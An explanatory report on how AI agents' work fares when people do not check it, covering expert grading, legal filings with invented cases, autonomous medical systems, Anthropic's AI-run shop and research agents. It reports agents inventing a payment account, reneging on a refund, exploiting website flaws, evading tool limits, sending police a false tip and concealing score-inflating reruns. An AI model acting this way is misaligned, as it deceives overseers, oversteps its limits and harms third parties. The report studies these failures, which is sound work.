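METR has also begun to test work that relies heavily on judgement. In the November update that put the longest time horizon at 27 hours, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting point.

One of these tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal also reports that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use and that Opus 5.5 was borderline above the bar.

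These statements can both be true, because a design might meet a minimum standard and still not be worth METR's time and money to run. Both articles rely on MIT Technology Review's coverage of the update, so their agreement that METR found no usable design is only one piece of evidence.

Designing a good evaluation takes some of the same skill that GPT-6 Astra lacked in its pilot experiment. The designer has to think of all the reasons other than ability that a score could be low or high. A model that attributes a low score to a lack of ability when the token budget was too tight would probably design evaluations with the same flaw.

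Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. METR has few judgement-heavy tasks. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" than others. A rise from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year is fast, but nobody could extrapolate from it the way METR does from time horizons.

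### How far experts agree with one another

If experts disagree about what is good, a model can fail to satisfy one of them without doing anything wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much this matters in choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence.

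Even on those pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement would presumably be lower on an ordinary pair of proposals, without the discussion or the filter. A single expert's opinion of a piece of research, favorable or not, is therefore fairly weak evidence of its quality.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferred answer 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. It is clearer that the model did worse than people. This was in August 2026, and Anthropic has since released two better versions of the model. But a firm that used Fable 5 to choose between proposals would have made choices little better than random, probably with well-written explanations for them.

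### Are the experts too strict?

Reviewers may judge AI work unfairly because they know an AI did it, or because they hold it to a standard that people don't meet either. Epoch AI's graders were also judging whether AI could do parts of their own jobs, which may have biased them.

METR's code study deals with the first two problems better than the others do, because its maintainers didn't know who had written the code and reviewed human work by the same rules. They were very strict with the human work, so without it for comparison the models would have looked considerably worse than they were. One remaining weakness is that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects had merged them, and accepted those more readily. That would make the human acceptance rate too high and the adjusted scores for AI too low, though the maintainers would have had to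 recognise a great many changes to account for the whole gap.

A score of 100% on Epoch AI's rubric means work that its staff would accept from an employee, but employees don't always produce such work on the first attempt. Ho writes that he usually gets a lot of helpful comments from colleagues on his articles. An employee's first draft might also score well below 100%. If it scored 90%, Fable 5.2's 82% would be close to the score of a colleague's draft before any comments. Grading employees' first drafts blind, alongside the models', would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

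Any firm can make the same comparison. Suppose the sales director of the espresso-machine company reads 20 market reports written by AI and 20 by the firm's analyst, with the names removed. She accepts nine of the AI's reports and 15 of the analyst's. METR's method divides the AI's acceptance rate of 45% by the analyst's 75% to give 60%, because the director rejects some work even from an analyst the firm trusts. The sample is small, so 60% is a rough estimate. The method also assumes that the faults behind the rejections are equally serious in both sets. If she rejected the analyst's reports for their layout and the AI's for wrong market sizes, the adjusted rate would overstate the quality of the AI's work.

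Even a lenient reader would object to the worst faults: the invented footnotes, the website that gives wrong predictions, and the finding that comes from a badly chosen setting. The cluttered graphic and the verbose code are more debatable. METR says documentation and tidy code could matter less once AIs do most of the programming, because AIs type faster and remember more than people do. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, since big projects probably need both no matter who works on them.

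A model may well satisfy an expert who wants to be impressed before it satisfies one who needs something specific. When Fable 5.2 launched, Mollick asked it for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers. With no further feedback, it made a video with a twist ending that he judged to be at the level of a human expert. The model was free to choose the subject and style, and many different videos would have been impressive. Epoch AI's graphic, by contrast, had to convey a particular finding in a particular style.

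### What the experts noticed

The models did better on well-defined work than on open-ended work. In Hong and colleagues' tasks, they did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depended on judgement or on picking up a pattern from examples. METR's results in November were similar. Well-defined work is also the easiest to test automatically, so a firm that judges AI by its test scores will mostly see the work AI does best.

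Adding instructions to the brief could address some of the experts' objections. METR expects that telling an agent to write tests and documentation would help. Providing examples is less certain to help, because Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still made a cluttered one.

A firm can also turn a complaint into a test. After the Portugal forecast, the espresso-machine company could have a program confirm that every market figure comes from a table of café machines. That would prevent the same mistake in Spain, but it wouldn't catch a forecast based on cafés replacing their machines every two years when they keep them for ten. Someone who knows the trade has to notice that mistake once before anyone can write a test for it.

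AI judges could make this easier if they could detect such faults on their own. METR pointed out in 2025 that developers could then train models on qualities that ordinary tests can't measure, which might close the gap between test scores and expert opinion. But in August 2026 Fable 5 was barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals, and in November the models that Epoch AI tested still preferred their own work to better work by people.

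## What has happened where AI work was used unchecked?

Courts have fined lawyers for filing AI-written briefs that cite nonexistent cases, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. But some clinics have used AI since 2018 to screen patients for eye disease without a clinician reading the images, and researchers have measured how often the AI is wrong. Most organisations seem to have been more cautious than the lawyers and have kept a person closely involved in the AI agent's work.

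### How closely firms watch their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. They focused on 86 agents that were already in use or in a pilot. The builders of 60 of these agents reported how many steps the agent takes before a person has to intervene. Of those 60, 68% take at most ten steps, and 47% take fewer than five. Ten steps might be enough to answer a customer's question about an order, but not to research and build the espresso company's forecast.

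People also did most of the checking. Among 31 builders who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to confirm that the output was right. About half used another AI model as a judge, often together with a person. In the interviews, every team with an AI judge also used human reviewers. Some of these teams had the judge rate its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-confidence answers to experts and had people read a random sample of the rest, so presumably no one reviewed most of the confident answers before they went out.

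Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.

The survey had only 60 answers, so the figure of 68% could easily be off by 12 points, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. It also dates from April to November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Their caution made sense then, because even in December 2025 the best model still failed often at customer support. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Builders may have loosened their limits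 since the survey.

Anthropic's Economic Index covers far more people but shows less about whether they check Claude's work. Its researchers have Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations, such as how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, in which the user learns, asks for feedback or refines the work with Claude, and 45% as automation. The share in which users handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth had risen from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32%. Automation was more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its API.

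Automation in this sense includes cases where the user checks the result. A user who asks for a letter, gets it in one go and reads it twice before sending it counts as automating.

Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Its success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours through the API and about 19 hours in chat. One likely reason for the difference is that people in a chat can split up a long task and correct Claude as it goes. But people also choose what to ask for, and may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at. Claude judged success from the conversations alone, so a task would still count as a success if the user discovered an error a week later.

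The latest edition of the index, published in June, includes a survey of users (Anthropic, 2026). According to Enterprise DNA, a training company, about half of the roughly 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. The respondents already use AI, and they were giving their opinion of what it can do.

At Anthropic, it has become impractical for employees to read everything their AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read all of their agents' output. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. If other firms reach this point, much of their AI output will go unread because nobody has time to read it, whether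 or not anyone has decided that this is safe.

### Court filings with invented cases

In 2023, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The chatbot supplied six cases that didn't exist. When he asked whether they were real, it replied that they were, and he cited them in court. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

A California lawyer drafted an appeal, had ChatGPT improve the writing, ran the new version through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed it without reading it. Even after those checks, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were invented. The appeals court fined him $10,000 in September 2025. It refused to award anything to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to the fake quotations.

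In an insurance dispute the same year, a lawyer at one firm used AI research tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who put it into the brief without knowing AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Some penalties have been larger, such as the roughly $110,000 in sanctions and costs in a federal case in Oregon.

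Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He was adding about two cases a week in early 2025 and two or three a day by that autumn. The total passed 500 in November 2025 and had passed 1,200 by April 2026. More than half of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no professional duty to supervise AI and often no access to a legal database.

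More people are using AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for fakes, so the growing count doesn't show that AI invents cases more often than it used to. Despite fines and wide publicity, some people still skip even the easy check of whether a cited case exists.

### Deloitte's refund

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps it penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. He then found about 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

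Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for part of the work. The new version listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte didn't say that AI had caused the errors, though invented references are a typical fault of such models.

Deloitte's consultants wrote the report with AI's help, so this wasn't strictly a case of unsupervised AI. But Deloitte was supposed to check the report before delivering it, and the department before publishing it, and neither noticed the false references. The department said the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations when the work behind them was so flawed. The department may be right that a recommendation can be sound despite a false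 footnote, but readers use footnotes to judge whether it is sound, and they can't do that if some sources don't exist.

A month later, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it stood by the recommendations and had used AI selectively, to support a small number of citations.

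Both governments had published their reports, so outsiders who knew the literature could read them. Most consulting reports go only to the client. If the espresso company had bought its Portugal forecast from a consulting firm, no academic would have come across it and looked up its sources.

### Medical systems that act without a clinician

Medicine has better data because regulators usually require evidence before a system can act alone. IDx-DR, a retinal screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, only checks patients with diabetes for eye disease. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software refers the patient to an eye specialist if it finds signs of more than mild disease, and otherwise recommends a return visit in 12 months. It can also reject photographs that are too poor to judge.

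Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They compared the software's results with those of an independent centre that used better images. Among 819 patients with usable results, the software detected 87.2% of the 198 who had the disease (its sensitivity), missing about 25, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

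For a clinic, the more useful figure is the share of cleared patients who have the disease. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would miss about 13 of the 100. It would correctly clear about 816 of the other 900 and send the remaining 84 to a specialist unnecessarily. Around 1.5% of the patients it clears would therefore have the disease. Most of them could be screened again a year later, so a miss usually delays treatment rather than preventing it.

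#### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports by itself only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. It sends all the others to a radiologist, so people still do most of the work. European rules have allowed this use since 2022.

Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested the system in 2023 on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Specialist radiologists reread every image to establish the right answer.

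| | AI | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

The AI did so well partly because it rarely called an X-ray normal. A system that sent every image to a radiologist would score 100% on both rows and save no work. This AI would have reported 130 of the 1,529 X-rays alone, 120 of them correctly, sparing radiologists about 8% of the images.

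The other ten X-rays were abnormal, and one of them had a critical finding. About one in 13 of the unread reports would therefore have been wrong, despite the sensitivity of 99.1%. The proportion is high because 72% of the patients in the study had abnormal X-rays. If only 20% had, and the system was otherwise equally accurate, fewer than 1% of its unread reports would have been wrong. A hospital with mostly sick patients could therefore have a much higher share of wrong unread reports than a clinic that uses the same system to X-ray healthy job applicants. The study also used old images, so it can't show how doctors or patients would have acted on the errors.

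#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system asks patients about their health and medicines, and can then send the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. It covers about 190 common drugs. The state excluded controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and the system is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

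Utah requires that doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before they take effect. After that, the system can act alone in that class. Even if the doctors find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Doctronic's evidence before the pilot was weaker. Doctronic reported that its AI had agreed with doctors on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is different work from renewing a prescription. The main risk in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient, such as a pregnancy or a new drug that interacts with the old one, and the patient doesn't mention it. Agreement with doctors also shows little about mistakes the AI and doctors both make.

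Each of these systems chooses between a few outcomes and can pass the patient to a person, so it has less freedom than the agent that wrote the espresso report. This makes its errors possible to count, but also limits what the medical results can show about open-ended office work.

### A shop run by Claude

Running a shop is much more open-ended. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, and nobody had to approve its decisions. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves when it asked.

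Claudius started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At the end of March it insisted that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

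Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't have hired Claudius. The small budget limited the damage, but a person checking prices once a day would have stopped the losses on the cubes, and probably the discounts as well.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better software for tracking customers, stock and costs, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks when the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

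Adding an AI supervisor helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved exceptions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash granted customers' requests for leniency roughly eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggested that an AI manager shares its employee's weaknesses when both are based on the same model.

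People could still talk Claudius, the AI running the shop, into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to buy onions in advance at a fixed price until someone pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal installed a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock and to buy a PlayStation 5. That version ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

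Anthropic's staff and the reporters were trying to trick the agent, which most customers of an office shop wouldn't do, but a business with more at stake would attract people with better reasons to try. The model, tools and procedures changed together in both phases, so the shop's recovery doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better AI.

An AI agent can also make more profit by behaving worse. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model in its simulated vending business, with an average final balance of about $8,000 from a start of $500. During the simulation, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which an owner who checked only the bank balance would have missed.

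### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on other organisations' websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

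Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In the best-known case, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one page described the murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms, according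 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The tip did no known harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

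Anthropic had a complete record of what the model did, but it seems nobody had looked for this kind of problem. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July. The reviewers first searched for serious cybersecurity incidents, and only later for milder ones such as unwanted form submissions. Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

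A firm that keeps logs of its agents' work is in much the same position. It can use the logs to find out what went wrong, but they prevent nothing until someone reads or searches them. Spot checks of finished work might not help either. An agent could deliver an excellent market report after filling in a competitor's enquiry form with a false name, and the report would contain no trace of it.

### Failures without a denominator

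Calculating a failure rate from the number of known failures, $k$, also requires the number of pieces of AI work that people used unchecked, $N$, and the share of all failures that became public, $d$. The failure rate is then $k/(dN)$.

Charlotin's count of known failures in court filings was about 1,200 in April 2026. That count is compatible with very different failure rates, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents were filed unchecked or what share of the bad ones came to light. If people had filed five million unchecked and half of the bad ones had come to light, the failure rate would be about 0.05%. If they had filed only 100,000 and one in ten of the bad ones had come to light, it would be 12%. The first rate might be lower than that of tired lawyers working without AI, while the second would make it reckless to file anything unread.

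Public cases leave out the unchecked work that was fine. A lawyer who files an unread brief with accurate citations has good reason not to tell anyone, since she has probably broken her profession's rules. This omission makes unchecked AI work look worse in news stories than it is. Public cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed or that nobody traced to AI, which has the opposite effect.

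The share of errors that become public probably differs from field to field. In court, an opponent has a motive to look up every citation, and judges publish their decisions. A confidential market report has no such opponent. Law may therefore have more public failures than consulting only because lawyers get caught more often.

| Setting | Known failures | Out of how many? |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | More than 1,200 decisions by April 2026 | Unknown |
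| Deloitte's government reports | Two well-known cases in 2025 | Unknown |
| Retinal screening trial | About 25 missed cases of disease | 198 patients with the disease, 819 in total |
| Danish X-ray study | 10 abnormal X-rays called normal | 130 that the AI would have reported alone |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Four kinds of unintended action | Not published |

The shop falls somewhere in between. Its accounts include the good weeks and the bad, so they give a fair picture of how that business did, but it is only one business, with unusual customers.

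Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic has published such figures for more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The search had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

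The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,000, but the model hadn't become any safer. In most of the added transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything. For someone about to give an agent internet access, the relevant denominator is the number of runs in which the agent could have done harm, which is much smaller than 481 million.

AI agents can overstep their task at a very high rate when a test gives them both the opportunity and a reason to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This figure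 isn't an estimate for office work, where nobody asks the agent to break into a network.

Better figures for law or consulting would require a random sample of AI-assisted work, including work that nobody has complained about. For court filings, a program could check whether every cited case exists, though researchers would still need to find out which filings AI had helped to write. For market reports, an expert would need to read each one in the sample. Without that review, a mistake like the one in the Portugal forecast wouldn't appear in any count of AI failures, because the firm would treat it as poor sales.

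## Which failures persist, and what causes them?

In 2025, most faults in AI's freelance work were easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations from the Remote Labor Index and sorted the graders' written reasons for rejecting projects into four kinds.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Below professional quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
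| Incomplete or malformed | 35.7% | A video that runs eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Broken files | 17.6% | An empty file, or one in an unusable format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some deliverables had several faults. A client would notice most of these faults soon after opening the files. The agents often missed them because they couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking closely at a building, a game or a website.

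Simple errors are rarer in the newest models, as Mollick found with Claude Fable 5.2. When the model built its website on Auden's course, it had other agents check every word and compare the claims with the sources. But it didn't detect on its own that its first version was joyless. Some models still invent facts, as Muse Spark 1.3's results in the legal test show, but most of the faults that persist in the best models wouldn't show up in a quick look at the finished work.

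### Giving up on good ideas too early

The most detailed evidence of poor judgement comes from agents that tried to do original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it is used to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

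Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the human researchers' first approaches.

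The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. They started with the most ambitious one, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was weak. They repeated this until they reached their least interesting idea. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 100 or so hours.

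Small tests are a poor way to reject an idea. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests a good idea once will wrongly drop it 70% of the time. An agent with three good ideas, each tested once, will drop all three about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$).

Kirgis and colleagues found five causes of failure in the agents' logs:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper requires, and treated thin evidence as enough.
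- They didn't respond creatively to criticism of their research design. They narrowed their claims or added caveats instead.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They had a poor sense of time and money. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it again.
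- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which is enough for a conference to reject a paper without reviewing it.

The agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. For example, an agent warned that its market figure includes home espresso machines might add a footnote but leave its forecast unchanged.

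Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed instead. The researchers include Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, and the team discloses that such views could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the choice of model and scaffold caused the failures by giving the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Most of the failures recurred, but the new agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited what it could do in advanced AI research, and several stronger models have come out since.

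### Reports that claim too much

The agents at least reported their results honestly in the rejected papers. They withdrew their more exciting claims when those failed, and reported negative results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two other models were much less candid.

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It compared their methods with a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the human method.

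On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from tricks outside the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports made the results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own.

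Both reports also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely credited the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked every sentence could have approved them. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to look at the training runs or know the earlier research. Similarly, only a close look at the missing answers would have exposed GPT-6 Astra's mistake with its token budget.

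Newer models were probably trained on descriptions of the human method but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. This suggests that these models have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

AI agents don't always exaggerate. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its reruns from Epoch AI but honestly reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues tested it. The difference might be because Epoch AI gave it a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers, but the two tests also differed in many other ways.

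Agents can also be underconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines agents that try to reproduce published findings from the original code and data. They succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. A firm that reviewed all the work its agent reported low confidence in would have spent most of that time on work that was fine. Neither these agents nor the overconfident ones could be trusted to flag their own bad work.

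### Different results from the same request

A single trial may not show a firm whether an agent can do a task reliably. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues had agents attempt each everyday task three times in the same set-up. Of the 84,600 attempts, 42.9% passed. The agents passed all three times in 26.5% of cases and failed all three times in 40.1%. In the remaining third, whether the user got good work would have depended on the attempt.

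Better models are more consistent. When an agent passes one of its three attempts, the chance that it also passes the other two is 45% for GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model, 78% for GPT-6 Astra, and 62% across all the models. The most accurate agent in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* was also the most consistent.

Some of this variation arises because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it may open a different file on one attempt than on another. Every later step then builds on what it found. In ShellBench, such differences have many chances to affect the result, because the typical task comes with 188 files, including outdated notices and conflicting records. Some of the variation may also come from the AI judge, which can give different verdicts on the same work.

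### Correct answers with a harmful step

An agent can get the answer right and still do something its user would object to. ShellBench has separate requirements for correctness and safety. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed at least one safety requirement. The rate ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 14.2%, about twice that of Claude Fable 5.2.

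In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended paying something twice, gave a wrong invoice total, or included June's charges in a payment for May. In another task, 15% left login details, private staff information or other confidential material in an archive meant to be sent out. The most common failure was an omission. In one planning task, about three-quarters of attempts didn't properly allow for a child who needed collecting from school at 3:45.

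Koc and colleagues stress that these are failures to meet a written requirement, and that nobody measured actual harm. When people rechecked a sample of the AI judge's safety verdicts, they upheld only 10 of 17 fails and overturned three of 84 passes. Because passes are much more common than fails, even a small share of wrong passes could mean many missed failures. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 11.2%.

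Short requests probably cause some of these failures. The median request has 43 words, and few users would think to write "don't send our staff's private details to strangers". A human assistant would usually know this, but the agent has to work it out from the files. Clearer instructions would help with the dangers the user can foresee.

### Learning on the job

An AI model may repeat a mistake that a new human assistant would probably make only once, such as forgetting the school run. The model normally doesn't change as people use it, so it can learn from one job to the next only through notes or other records that the software around it gives back to it.

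Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models improve over repeated playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played it 30 times. None of them improved, although they could take notes and were told that only the last few playthroughs would count.

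The models' results in the game reflect frequent mistakes and too little experimentation. Mistakes cause "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also kept choosing similar sets of cards, although they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment, much as the research agents failed to explore. With an experienced player's strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

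That result is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* benchmark (EBR-bench) now measures learning by comparing agents that play ten times with agents that play twice. In July, the extra practice made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one set-up, and other leading models gained two or three. Leading models now score higher on average than the median person Epoch AI recruited to play under similar conditions.

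GPT-6 Astra improved the most. Epoch AI reported in October that it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used the card too, so finding it was arguably a good example of learning. GPT-6 Astra also did well in a different set of unfamiliar games, where it needed fewer actions than people did to complete the levels it solved, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

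Note-taking is still a weak point. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes.

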